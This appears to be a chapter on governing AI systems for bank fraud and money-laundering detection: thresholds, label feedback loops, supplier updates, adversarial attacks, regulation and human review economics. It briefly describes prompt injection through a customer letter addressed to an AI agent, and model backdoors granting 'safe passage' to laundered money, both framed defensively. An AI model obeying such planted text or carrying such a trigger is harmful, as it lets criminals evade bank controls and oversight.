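An exception list names customers or payments that the system should not flag, usually because earlier alerts about them were false positives. A bank might add a man who shares his name with a sanctioned person. If the entry contains only the name, the system won't flag the sanctioned person either. The entry should include the man's date of birth and the sanctions listing it refers to, and it should expire so that someone has to review it.

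Documents are a greater risk when an AI agent reads them. A customer could write a letter containing a sentence addressed to the agent instead of the bank. Filters may miss such a sentence, so the bank should also prevent an agent that has read the letter from closing the case without approval.

### A threshold raised to clear a backlog

The invented bank now closes 3,400 low-scoring alerts a month automatically, which leaves 7,390 for reviewers. In November, the reviewers fall 2,600 alerts behind. The team leader, who can edit the settings, raises the alert threshold, so reviewers receive only 4,790 alerts a month and clear the backlog within a month.

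The 2,600 missing alerts include the 600 low-scoring ones on new accounts that the validators had told the bank to keep sending to reviewers. They also include 37 that reviewers would have found suspicious. But in the monthly report, the share of alerts that reviewers find suspicious has risen from 10.2% (757 of 7,390) to 15.0% (720 of 4,790). A committee that saw only this percentage would conclude that the system had improved.

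Separate approval would have stopped the change at the start. The settings page stores the new threshold as a request, along with the old value, the reason and an end date. The system applies the new threshold only after someone outside the alert team approves it. The real reason for this change was to clear the backlog, and a compliance officer would see that this has nothing to do with the risk of the payments.

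Before the officer decides, the system applies the proposed threshold to October's alerts, whose outcomes the bank already knows. It lists the 37 suspicious alerts that would have disappeared, so the officer can read those cases instead of relying on a percentage. This test works well only for raising a threshold. Lowering one produces alerts on payments that nobody has examined, so reviewers would first have to examine a sample.

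An automatic record protects against someone who bypasses the request page, such as an administrator who edits the database directly. Every night, a program that the alert team cannot switch off compares the thresholds in use with the approved ones and reports any difference to compliance and internal audit. The decision log stores each payment's score and threshold, so the bank can then find and review the payments that scored between the old threshold and the new one.

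These controls fail if senior managers also want fewer alerts. According to the US Department of Justice, U.S. Bank capped its alerts between 2009 and 2014 based on its staffing levels instead of the risk. The bank's own tests showed it was missing suspicious transactions, and it responded by ending the tests. Such test results should therefore go directly to the board's audit committee as well as to the managers who pay for the reviewers.

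### How mistaken closures train the model

Reviewers can also change what the system flags without changing its settings, because the bank may train it on their decisions. Suppose criminals pay students to pass stolen money through their accounts. Each quarter, the bank handles 1,000 payments that fit this pattern, of which 100 are illicit, and at first the system flags all of them. Reviewers are used to seeing students receive odd sums, so they recognise only 40 of the 100 illicit payments and wrongly close the other 60.

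The training data now contain 40 payments labelled suspicious and 960 labelled legitimate. The model learns that 4% of these payments are illicit, when the true figure is 10%, and gives them lower scores. Suppose the next quarter also has 100 illicit payments and the model flags only 50 of them. Reviewers still recognise 40% of the illicit payments they see, so they find 20. The bank labels the other 80 as legitimate, including the 50 that nobody examined. If the model flags only 25 out of 100 illicit payments after the next round of training, reviewers find 10.

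The share of illicit payments in the training data has fallen from 4% to 2% and then to 1%, although the reviewers have not become worse and the criminals have not changed their behaviour. In the bank's statistics, the crime seems to be disappearing. A bribed reviewer could deliberately produce the same effect by closing selected alerts.

To break the loop, the bank can store a closed alert as "unconfirmed" instead of "legitimate" and give it less weight in training. A second reviewer can decide a random sample of cases without seeing the first decision. The bank can also add labels from police inquiries and fraud victims' complaints. Validators should keep some confirmed cases out of the training data and test each retrained model on them before release.

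The bank also needs to examine some payments that raised no alert. Only about one in 4,900 of these is illicit, so a sample drawn from all of them would contain almost no illicit payments. But in the second quarter of this example, a sample of 50 unflagged student payments would contain about 5. Sampling therefore works best when someone already suspects which pattern the model no longer detects.

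The same loop can occur in employment. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against a demographic group. If the employer retrains the system on its own output, the bias can grow.

### Updates from suppliers

A supplier can change a model without asking any of the bank's committees. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its model guidance that a bank may never receive a supplier's code, data or methodology. The Federal Reserve still considers it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and development data, have the model validated, and keep checking whether it remains accurate and suitable.

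The bank can test an update without access to the code. Before installing it, the bank runs the old and new versions on the same month of payments, while only the old version makes decisions. If both versions raise 10,790 alerts but 900 of them concern different payments, comparing the totals would not reveal the change. Validators can read a sample of those 900 and decide whether the update needs a full validation. The contract should require advance notice of updates and continued access to the old version for an agreed period, so that the bank can return to it or reconstruct earlier decisions.

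This kind of comparison would probably not find a backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy AI in finance, lists "safe passage" for laundered money among the possible results of a backdoor. To reduce the risk, the bank can ask where the model's components came from and accept only updates with the supplier's digital signature. It can also keep some fixed rules, independent of the model, that raise an alert for certain payments whatever their score.

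### Attacks and defences in tests

How much an attacker can achieve depends heavily on which changes researchers allow. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on several public datasets, then altered the test cases to mislead it. The attacker knew the model's internal workings. In one version, the attacker could alter any field slightly, even if the result was an impossible record. In another, the attacker could alter only fields that a real customer or fraudster might control, and the record had to remain valid.

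The table gives the model's PR-AUC, a ranking score similar to average precision, where 1 is perfect. The last two columns show the restricted attack against a defended model. Adversarial training adds manipulated cases with correct labels to the training data, and clipping pulls extreme values back into the usual range.

| Data | No attack | Any field | Controllable fields only | With adversarial training | With clipping |
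|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |
| Loan defaults (Lending Club) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |

For online payments, the unrestricted attack made the model almost useless, but the restricted one hardly affected it, because much of the useful information was in fields the attacker could not alter. Loan applicants supply more of the data the model relies on, so the restriction gave no protection. A bank can therefore design a model to give more weight to facts it observes itself, such as the age of an account, than to facts the customer declares.

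Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, but clipping helped on none of them. On the two payment datasets, the model did worse with clipping than with no defence.

The result of a security test also depends on when the testers enforce the rules. When Zeng and colleagues ran an unrestricted attack on the loan data and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 successful ones remained. When the attack followed the rules from the start, it produced about 2,832. A bank that pays for a security test should ask which method the testers used, because discarding invalid records afterwards could make a vulnerable model look safe.

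These results are limited because the researchers used only a tenth of each dataset and measured the permitted changes in statistical units, not in the money or effort a criminal would need to make them. They also did not test the restricted attack on decision-tree models by themselves, which are common in fraud detection.

Launderers can also change where the money goes without altering the other details of each payment. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated IBM bank data, using a model that analyses the network of payments between accounts. The attacker could redirect illicit payments only to other accounts involved in laundering, and could not add payments or change their amounts.

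When the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments, PR-AUC fell by up to a fifth. Redirecting 5% or fewer reduced it by less than 5%. Random redirection did much less damage, so the attacker's knowledge of the model mattered. After adversarial training, the targeted attack reduced PR-AUC about as much as random redirection had in the undefended model. Performance without an attack changed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

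The attacker in this experiment knew the model's parameters and the whole payment network, which hardly any launderer would, so real losses from this type of attack should be smaller. But real launderers can open new accounts and split payments, which the experiment did not allow.

### Whom the rules bind

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, one of the postponed provisions on high-risk AI systems, covers providers, including companies that develop such systems for their own use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. If a system continues to learn after its release, they must reduce the risk that biased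 outputs influence its later inputs.

The article sets no minimum score and does not specify how strong an attack the system must withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

The article does not apply to most systems that detect money laundering, because they are not high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) support this reading. Their part on Annex III also excludes staff monitoring systems that serve only to meet external legal obligations or protect company assets. A model that searches only for theft by employees could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, although the wording of Annex III alone suggests otherwise. An employer that also used the model's scores in performance reviews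 would lose this exclusion.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their computer systems. This covers threshold changes and supplier updates, whether or not the AI Act classes the system as high-risk. NIST's classification is voluntary, but a bank can use it as a checklist for security tests.

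China regulates algorithm security through its provisions on recommendation algorithms in online information services, in force since March 2022. The provisions apply to companies that use these algorithms to provide online services in mainland China. They define recommendation algorithms to include those that rank content or dispatch work, so they cover a platform that assigns orders to couriers. They probably do not cover a bank's internal transaction monitoring.

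The Chinese provisions make the company primarily responsible for algorithm security. It must have rules and suitable staff for reviewing algorithms, protecting data, preventing online fraud and responding to security incidents. It must also regularly check its models, data and results. Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities and carry out security assessments. The provisions use a broader idea of security than Article 15 of the AI Act, since they also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

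### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

The Chinese provisions also require companies to publish the basic principles and main workings of their algorithms. Publishing this for fraud and money laundering controls carries the same risk as a detailed refusal letter, because criminals can read it too. American banks must report cash transactions above a public limit of $10,000. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) recounts how criminals responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits, a practice Congress outlawed in 1986. Banks therefore set their own additional thresholds and keep them confidential.

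Even partial knowledge of how a model works may help an attacker. *When AI Meets Wall Street* describes experiments on card and online fraud data in which attacks that concentrated on selected features needed about 75% fewer queries to the model. A bank that announced which factors count most might save fraudsters some of those queries.

Supporters of openness reply that secrets leak. Jensen and colleagues point to bank employees who helped launderers, and warn that confidential thresholds can give a false sense of security. They also developed a way to look for leaks. If launderers know a threshold, there should be unusually many transactions just below it and unusually few just above it. The method sorts transactions into bands by size, fits a smooth curve to the bands further from the threshold, and uses the curve to estimate what the nearby bands would contain if nobody were avoiding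 it:

ζ = Σ_below (n_i − e_i) + Σ_above (e_i − n_i)

Here n_i is the observed share of transactions in band i, and e_i is the share the curve predicts. Suppose the curve predicts 3.0% of transactions just below the threshold and 2.8% just above it, while the bank observes 3.4% and 2.5%. Then ζ is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that some customers know the threshold.

The researchers applied the method to about 300,000 transactions from 2019 at Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and found no sign of a leak. Only one of their five estimates was above zero, and its margin of error included zero. When the bank later abolished one of the thresholds, transaction sizes did not change significantly. In simulations, the method reliably detected avoidance that affected 0.5% of transactions but often missed it at 0.1%, so a few well-informed launderers could have gone unnoticed.

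Openness also lets outsiders find weaknesses the company has missed. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (2025) describes a method that could greatly inflate a company's reported earnings while lowering its fraud risk scores by an average of 15%. It worked in about half of the years tested. The researchers published the method because they judged that the benefits of studying and fixing such weaknesses outweighed the risk. They argued that journalists and investors also check company accounts, and that few accountants have the skills to carry out the attack. Their argument is weaker for payments, which no journalist examines, and better software may narrow the skills gap.

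A company can avoid much of the conflict between secrecy and transparency by deciding separately what each audience needs to know. Jensen and colleagues published their method and code but withheld the thresholds, the transaction types and even the charts of real data. A bank could similarly publish the kinds of data it uses, its known error rates and who approves changes, and show exact thresholds and exception lists only to regulators and auditors. The public then has to trust those auditors, but customers can still see whether the bank uses their nationality or postcode.

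A bank should also test how much it depends on secrecy by giving a tester the thresholds and counting how many simulated illicit payments get through. At Spar Nord, other rules and models could flag transactions below the confidential limits, so a launderer who learned one limit would still have had to get past those too.

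## How much human review is enough

Even a well-protected system makes wrong decisions, and people have time to check only some of its output. A company can arrange human review at three levels. With case-by-case approval, a person confirms each decision before it takes effect. With exception handling, the system decides ordinary cases and a person decides the rest, such as alerts or cases where the model's confidence is low. With sampling, the system decides every case of a certain kind, and people check random samples and overall results afterwards.

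A bank will normally use all three approaches. At the hypothetical bank, a person might approve every account closure, while reviewers handle most alerts and the system closes 3,400 low-scoring alerts a month, of which people check only a sample.

The right amount of human review depends partly on how severe a mistake would be and whether the bank could reverse it. Closing an account can stop someone's wages from arriving, and money sent to a fraudster rarely comes back, but a transfer that arrives an hour late usually does little harm. Review adds most where the model is often wrong and the case file contains facts the model did not use. Volume limits how much review is possible, since nobody can read a million payments a month. The law also sets a minimum regardless of costs and benefits. From July 2027, for example, a person must take part in every account refusal in the EU.

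The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly recommends oversight in proportion to risk in its May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people, such as disciplinary proceedings, the EDPS recommends that more than one person check the decision independently, with a procedure for settling disagreements.

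The checklist also treats frequent human intervention as a sign that a system is badly designed. This makes more sense for automatic refusals than for alerts. Reviewers close most alerts, but the system raises them so that somebody will look. If reviewers overturned a third of automatic refusals, the bank should stop refusing people automatically.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the bank will close an alert unless someone reviews it. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *s* the chance that the reviewer recognises a real one, *M* the cost of a miss and *R* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pM*. With a review, the bank pays *R* and still loses *p*(1 − *s*)*M* on average, because the reviewer will wrongly close some real alerts. The review is worthwhile if

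*R* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* < *pM*, which simplifies to *p* × *s* × *M* > *R*.

Suppose missing a real alert costs a bank £5,000, a review costs £20, and reviewers recognise 80% of real alerts. The bank should then review any alert whose probability of being real is above 20 / (0.8 × 5,000) = 0.005, or one in 200.

The bank doesn't know *p*, but it can estimate *p* × *s* from its records as the share of alerts that reviewers pass on as suspicious. They passed on 8 of the 4,000 lowest-scoring alerts, or 0.2%. If all 8 were real, reviewing one of these alerts was worth about £10, half its cost. Reviewers passed on 5 of the 600 alerts on new accounts, so reviewing one of those was worth about £42. The validators' decision to keep people reading the new-account alerts therefore also makes financial sense.

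### Weaker reviewers and less review

If reviewers recognise only 40% of real alerts, the cut-off doubles to 0.01, because a review that finds half as many real cases is worth half as much. The arithmetic is correct within its assumptions, though it seems perverse that a bank with poor reviewers should review less.

How well reviewers recognise real alerts can determine where the bank sets its alert threshold. In the earlier example, a lower threshold produced 10,090 additional alerts, of which 100 (just under 1%) were real. Reviewing them is worth the cost if reviewers recognise 80% of real alerts. At 40%, the cost slightly exceeds the benefit, so a bank with weak reviewers would keep the higher threshold and miss all 100.

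The bank can raise *s* with training, more time per case or better information. For an alert with a 5% chance of being real, raising *s* from 0.4 to 0.8 is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × £5,000 = £100, five times the cost of the review.

A second review is also more valuable when reviewers are weak. Suppose one reviewer has closed an alert, and a colleague whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's could check it again. If each reviewer recognizes 40% of real alerts, the second review is worth doing when the alert had more than about a 1.7% chance of being real before the first review. If each recognizes 80%, the threshold rises to about 2.5%, because the first reviewer misses fewer real alerts. A bank with weaker reviewers should therefore review fewer alerts in total but more of them twice. In practice, two people reading the same file tend to make the same mistakes, so a second review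 is worth somewhat less than calculated here.

### What the rule leaves out

*R* covers only the reviewer's time, but a review can also harm the customer, for instance if the reviewer concludes that an innocent customer is suspicious. If this happens in 2% of reviews of legitimate cases and costs the customer £500 each time, it adds about £10 to the cost of a review. The cut-off at 80% recognition then rises from 0.5% to about 0.75%.

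When the system refuses or blocks by default, a review protects the customer. Let *q* be the chance that an automatic refusal is wrong, *r* the chance that a reviewer notices the error, *H* the harm to the customer and *R* the cost of a review. A review is worthwhile if *q* × *r* × *H* > *R*. If *R* is £20, *H* is £1,000 and *r* is 0.5, a person should check refusals when more than 4% of them are wrong. A bank that counted only its own losses would set *H* close to zero and check almost no refusals. This is presumably one reason the law does not leave the choice to banks.

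The cost of a miss, *M*, is the hardest number to defend. A bank can estimate a fine or a refund but can hardly put a price on harm to outsiders. If *M* is £50,000 instead of £5,000, the cut-off for *p* falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the bank should review less likely alerts too. Estimating *p* to three decimal places is of little use if *M* could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Thirty analysts

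The rule applies to each alert separately and doesn't account for a shortage of reviewers. At 20 minutes each, the invented bank's 10,790 alerts take about 3,600 hours a month to review. If an analyst spends 120 hours a month on reviews, the bank needs 30 analysts. Closing the 3,400 alerts automatically saves 850 hours, the work of about seven analysts. The lower threshold would require another 28 analysts, and the bank can't hire and train that many by next month, even if every review would pay for itself.

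When analysts are busy, each additional alert delays others, and this delay adds to the cost of a review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how to include this cost when a language model answers questions and can pass some to a human expert. The best policy is to pass a question to the expert if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the expert's fee plus the expected future cost of a longer queue. In the invented bank, if a backlog adds £15 to the £20 cost of a review, the cut-off rises from 0.5% to about 0.9%, then falls again as the queue clears.

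Reviews also provide feedback, which the simple rule doesn't take into account. The system learns whether it was right only in the cases it passes to the expert. If it becomes too confident about one type of case early on, it stops passing those cases on and gets no feedback that could correct the error. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which approaches the observed accuracy as reviews accumulate. They tested this in simulations with mathematical and medical questions and assumed that the expert is always right, which a compliance department can't assume.

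The timing of reviews can matter as much as the number of analysts. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated Brazil's instant payment system, Pix. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious transfer for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and if nobody decides in time, the transfer goes through. In the simulation, with the same number of analysts on duty at all hours, 52% of the alerts from one fixed rule expired before anyone decided. Matching shifts to when payments arrive cut this to 2% without adding working hours.

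Researchers compared two rules for sending payment alerts to simulated analysts. A fixed rule blocked payments with the highest scores and sent others for review, however long the queue was. A queue-aware rule sent fewer alerts when analysts were busy. With six analysts, fraud victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed rule and 22% under the queue-aware one. With three, the losses were nearly equal, at 32% and 31%, because 77% of the fixed rule's alerts expired. A bank that cuts its review team should therefore reconsider its alert rules at the same time.

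Zeimarani and colleagues also counted the harm to customers whose legitimate payments the bank refused, valuing it at 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. Including this harm hardly affected the comparison when the scoring model was good. With the poorest model they tested, the fixed rule refused about 423,000 legitimate transfers, and total costs reached 7.8 times the money the fraud put at risk. These results come from simulated fraud in a country where every bank uses the same rule, so the proportions would differ for a single real bank.

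### Assigning cases to analysts or the model

Analysts have different strengths, so a bank can also improve results by choosing who reviews which cases. Suppose Anna recognises 90% of cases involving stolen money and 80% of those involving forged documents, while Ben recognises 85% and 40%. One case of each kind arrives, and each analyst has time for one. If the stolen money case arrives first and goes to Anna because she is better at those, Ben gets the forgery, and together they recognise an average of 1.3 of the two cases. If they swap, the average rises to 1.65. The bank has to consider the whole batch to find the better assignment.

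Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, automated this kind of choice. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent. Another uses past decisions to predict how likely each analyst is to judge the case correctly. An optimisation program then divides the batch among the analysts and the fraud model to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's capacity. The method needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which is what a bank normally has.

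The researchers, most of them at the fraud detection company Feedzai, tested the method on a synthetic set of bank account applications. In their main scenarios, one missed fraud counted as much as about 18 wrongly rejected applicants. The method reduced the weighted total of errors by an average of 8.4%, but in one of six scenarios it was no better than assigning cases at random. The researchers also simulated the nine analysts and set their error rates. Real people may be harder to predict.

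A reviewer's accuracy changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes an assignment method that accounts for improvement with practice, followed by decline with fatigue. The fortieth alert of a shift may therefore have a lower *s* than the tenth, and the bank may do better to leave it until the morning. The EDPS recommends a simpler safeguard, a maximum workload per shift.

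Matching cases to analysts' skills can also distort staff appraisals. If the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's error rate goes up. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly selected cases to compare analysts fairly and check whether the estimates of their accuracy still hold.

### A money mule system in Singapore

The Singaporean bank OCBC has published results from a live system that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision-tree model that uses 280 facts about each customer, such as the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, of which analysts can investigate about 100. A score of at least 0.8 triggers an alert, and a language model turns the ten factors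 that most affected the score into a short explanation for the analyst.

In the new system's first month, analysts confirmed 89% of its alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the earlier fixed rules. Alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month, which implies that the team of three full-time analysts confirmed about 270 mules instead of 130.

This is better evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one month at one bank. The bank compared two periods instead of running both systems on randomly divided cases, so part of the difference could reflect a change in the mules. Analysts also read the model's explanation before they confirmed a case, which may have influenced them. In a test of the explanations on 20 confirmed alerts, the bank's chosen language model scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy. All three models tested sometimes exaggerated how much a factor had contributed.

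The share of useful alerts also does not show how many mules the bank missed. In tests on past data, the model found 82% of known mules, but the data covered only cases that somebody had already reviewed. It left out mules who had never attracted attention, so the true figure is probably lower.

The threshold of 0.8 is far above the cut-offs in the review rule. With the invented costs used earlier, reviewing a customer with a score of 0.8 would be worth 0.8 × 0.8 × £5,000 = £3,200. A bank that skips reviews worth nearly that much is short of analysts, and hiring more would save many times what it costs. However, the rule also depends on reliable probabilities for low scores. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their scores to match observed outcomes, and the two matched closely above 0.8. Below that, they had too few labelled cases to judge, so the bank does not know how likely a customer with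 a score of 0.3 is to be a mule.

### Workload estimates for Rwanda

In *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, Nahimana and Gaba (2026) set an even stricter threshold, so that about 90% of alerts would be real. They used a synthetic dataset of 9.5 million transactions and estimated the workload by assuming 20 minutes per alert, six productive hours per analyst per day and three possible transaction volumes.

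| Transactions a day | Alerts a day from the model | Analysts needed | Alerts a day from fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 51 | 3 | 106,600 |
| 5 million | 255 | 14 | 533,000 |
| 10 million | 510 | 28 | 1,066,000 |

At the lowest volume, the fixed rules would require nearly 6,000 analysts. But the model's workload is small because it misses almost all the laundering. In the test data, it found 64 of 1,697 laundering transactions (3.8%), while the fixed rules found 525 (31%). The researchers acknowledge this and expect tips, audits and information from other institutions to uncover some of the rest.

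The staffing estimates cover only the top of the four proposed score bands, where cases go straight to a decision on reporting. Cases in the second band get a full investigation, those in the third get light checks, and nobody reviews those in the fourth. A million transactions a day would produce about 2,350 alerts across the three reviewed bands. At 20 minutes each, these would need about 130 analysts instead of 3, although light checks should take less time.

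How far down the list to review depends mainly on *M*, the cost of a miss. The highest-scoring 1% of test transactions contained 13.9% of the laundering, so about 1.7% of them were laundering. If a miss costs £5,000, reviewing them all is worthwhile on average. But mobile money payments are often small. If a miss costs £500, the cut-off rises to a 5% chance of laundering, and most of those reviews cost more than they save.

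### When an AI agent should pass a case on

An AI agent can take over part of the review if it passes the right cases to a person. Sharma's fraud agent could answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate". It escalated none of the 60 synthetic test cases, although it got 21 of them wrong.

Sharma then tried a fixed rule that sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the scoring model and the model's score was clearly high or low (at least 0.65 or at most 0.35). The rule escalated 2 of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong in both. But Sharma wrote the rule after seeing the agent's mistakes and tested it on the same cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

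Even on those cases, the rule achieved little. The agent decided 58 of them alone and got 39 right. If a person had decided the other 2 correctly, the total would have been 41. A simple threshold on the model's score got 43 right without a person or an agent. The agent and the threshold were both wrong in 15 cases, which no rule based on their disagreement could have found. The sample was small and half of it was fraudulent, so the percentages would not apply to a real bank. The shared errors are a more general problem, because an agent that relies on the model's score will tend to repeat the model's mistakes.

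### Sampling alerts that closed automatically

When nobody reviews a group of automatically closed alerts, the bank can find out what it is missing only by checking a random sample. The miss rate is the share of these alerts that were real. If it is 1%, the chance that none of *n* random alerts was real is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. A bank that checks 299 random closed alerts and finds no real ones can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%.

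This assumes that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise a share *s*, the number of cases needed to show that the miss rate is below *m* is

*n* = log(0.05) / log(1 − *s* × *m*), rounded up.

With *s* at 0.8 and *m* at 1%, the bank needs to review 373 cases. At 15 minutes each, they take about 93 hours, a small part of the 850 hours that automatic closure saves.

A miss rate below 1% may still be too high. With 3,400 alerts closed a month, it could mean up to 34 missed cases, when the validators expected about 3. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, even perfect reviewers would have to check 2,995 random alerts without finding a miss, which is nearly all the alerts closed in a month. The bank can instead check 300 a month and combine ten months of results, but laundering methods may have changed since the oldest checks.

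Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, shows that past samples cannot guarantee anything about today's miss rate unless a bank assumes a limit on how quickly that rate changes. The bank then subtracts the possible increase since the sample was taken from the miss rate it is willing to accept, so older samples count for less. If it accepts 1% but thinks the rate may have risen by half a percentage point, it has to show a rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 sampled cases with no misses instead of 299.

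In Deng's method, the system may approve a group of payments automatically only while recent random checks indicate that the fraud rate is below a set limit. On one day in a dataset of online payments, the limit was 2%, and 6,643 recent checks had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the true rate was below 1.91%, so the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. People still handled 798 payments, deciding 490 themselves and checking a random 308 of those the system had approved.

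Analysts have to do these checks, which takes up some of the time automation is supposed to save. When Deng varied the share of payments chosen for random checks, people had to review 27.0% of all payments with 5% chosen, 23.2% with 10% and 37.6% with 30%. With too few checks, the system had too little evidence to approve more payments by itself, and with too many, the checks took up the time it had saved. The best rate differed between datasets. Deng simulated the checks and the delay before their results arrived, because the public data include neither.

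The bank should also add up the money involved, because counting only cases can lead it to underestimate its losses. In a dataset of European card payments, fraud made up about three times as large a share of automatically approved payments by value as by number.

### Sampling payments that raised no alert

Random sampling works much less well for the 989,210 payments a month that raise no alert at the invented bank, because only 200 of them are illicit. A sample of 299 would contain no illicit payment about 94% of the time, and the bank could then conclude only that the rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would mean almost 9,900 illicit payments, nearly ten times the month's actual total.

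The EDPS recommends sampling decision logs at a fixed rate, for example 10%, and including both positive and negative outcomes. Reviewing 10% of the 3,400 closed alerts would be manageable, at 340 a month, but reviewing 10% of payments without an alert would mean almost 99,000 a month and occupy about 275 analysts. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on the number of cases in it, so a bank should choose that number first.

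A company can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling suspicious groups more heavily. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses this method to build a smaller, cheaper test for language models that look for money laundering. It keeps every illicit transaction and the legitimate ones with high scores, and samples the rest. To estimate results for the full data, it weights each case by one divided by its chance of selection. A bank can weight its reviewed cases the same way, although it cannot keep every illicit payment because it does not know which ones are illicit.

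In the invented bank, 10,090 payments fall between the current threshold and the lower one it considered, and 100 of them are illicit. If the bank checks one in ten, it examines 1,009 payments, about 10 of them illicit. Reviewers who recognise 80% of illicit payments will find about 8. The bank multiplies 8 by ten because it checked only a tenth of the payments, then divides the result by 0.8 to account for the illicit payments reviewers miss. This gives an estimate of 100 real cases that the lower threshold would add, and the bank can apply the review rule to them before it hires anyone.

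The method works badly for the other 979,120 payments, which contain the remaining 100 illicit ones. If the bank checks one in 1,000 of them each month, it will find no illicit payments in at least nine months out of ten and estimate that it misses none. When it does find one, it will count that payment as 1,000, and its estimate will be at least ten times the true number. The bank would have to combine years of samples to get a useful estimate.

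As with the payments through students' accounts, targeted checks are more productive here than random ones. The bank can look at other payments by customers whom the police or fraud victims have reported. It can also run Jensen and colleagues' test for payments kept just below a confidential limit, and sample that range more heavily if it finds signs of them. But the bank cannot use these checks to calculate its overall miss rate, because it chose those payments for looking suspicious.

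## Whether reviewers catch the errors

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of real alerts, and that weak reviewers recognise 40%. A bank has to measure its own figure, and it can't infer this from how often reviewers overrule the system. Reviewers may overrule many decisions because they are good at spotting errors, or because they reject a lot of decisions whether or not they are wrong.

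### Ability and readiness to reject

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two explanations. Let H be the share of bad decisions that a reviewer rejects, and F the share of good decisions that the same reviewer rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The first measure, d′, is how well the reviewer tells good decisions from bad, and it is 0 for someone who rejects both equally often. The second, c, is lower the more readily the reviewer rejects decisions.

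Suppose software at the invented bank refuses 2,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and three reviewers each check every refusal.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals overturned | Correct refusals overturned | Override rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 160 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 12.5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| David | 190 of 200 | 360 of 1,800 | 27.5% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
| Emma | 55 of 200 | 495 of 1,800 | 27.5% | 0 | 0.60 |

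Emma overturns refusals at random. Her override rate equals David's and is more than twice Clara's, so a manager who took overrides as proof of careful review would rank her above Clara, even though Clara finds almost three times as many errors. David and Clara are equally able, but David is more suspicious. He corrects 30 more wrong refusals than Clara but also admits 270 more applicants whom the bank should have turned away. The bank's choice between them should depend on what each kind of error costs.

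A low override rate is also hard to interpret. Suppose a share π of the system's decisions is wrong, and reviewers override a share H of the wrong decisions and a share F of the correct ones. The override rate is then πH + (1 − π)F, and a bank that knows only this total can't work out π, H and F. It also needs some cases whose correct answers it already knows.

### Experiments on automation bias

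Wrong advice from an automated system can mislead trained reviewers. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among those with long experience.

Explanations can make reviewers more likely to miss errors. In another experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of which came with a recommendation from a machine learning model. Clinicians chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation. Banks that use a language model to write short reasons for each alert could face the same problem.

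In a third experiment, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied bias in the software's advice with 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce discrimination, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

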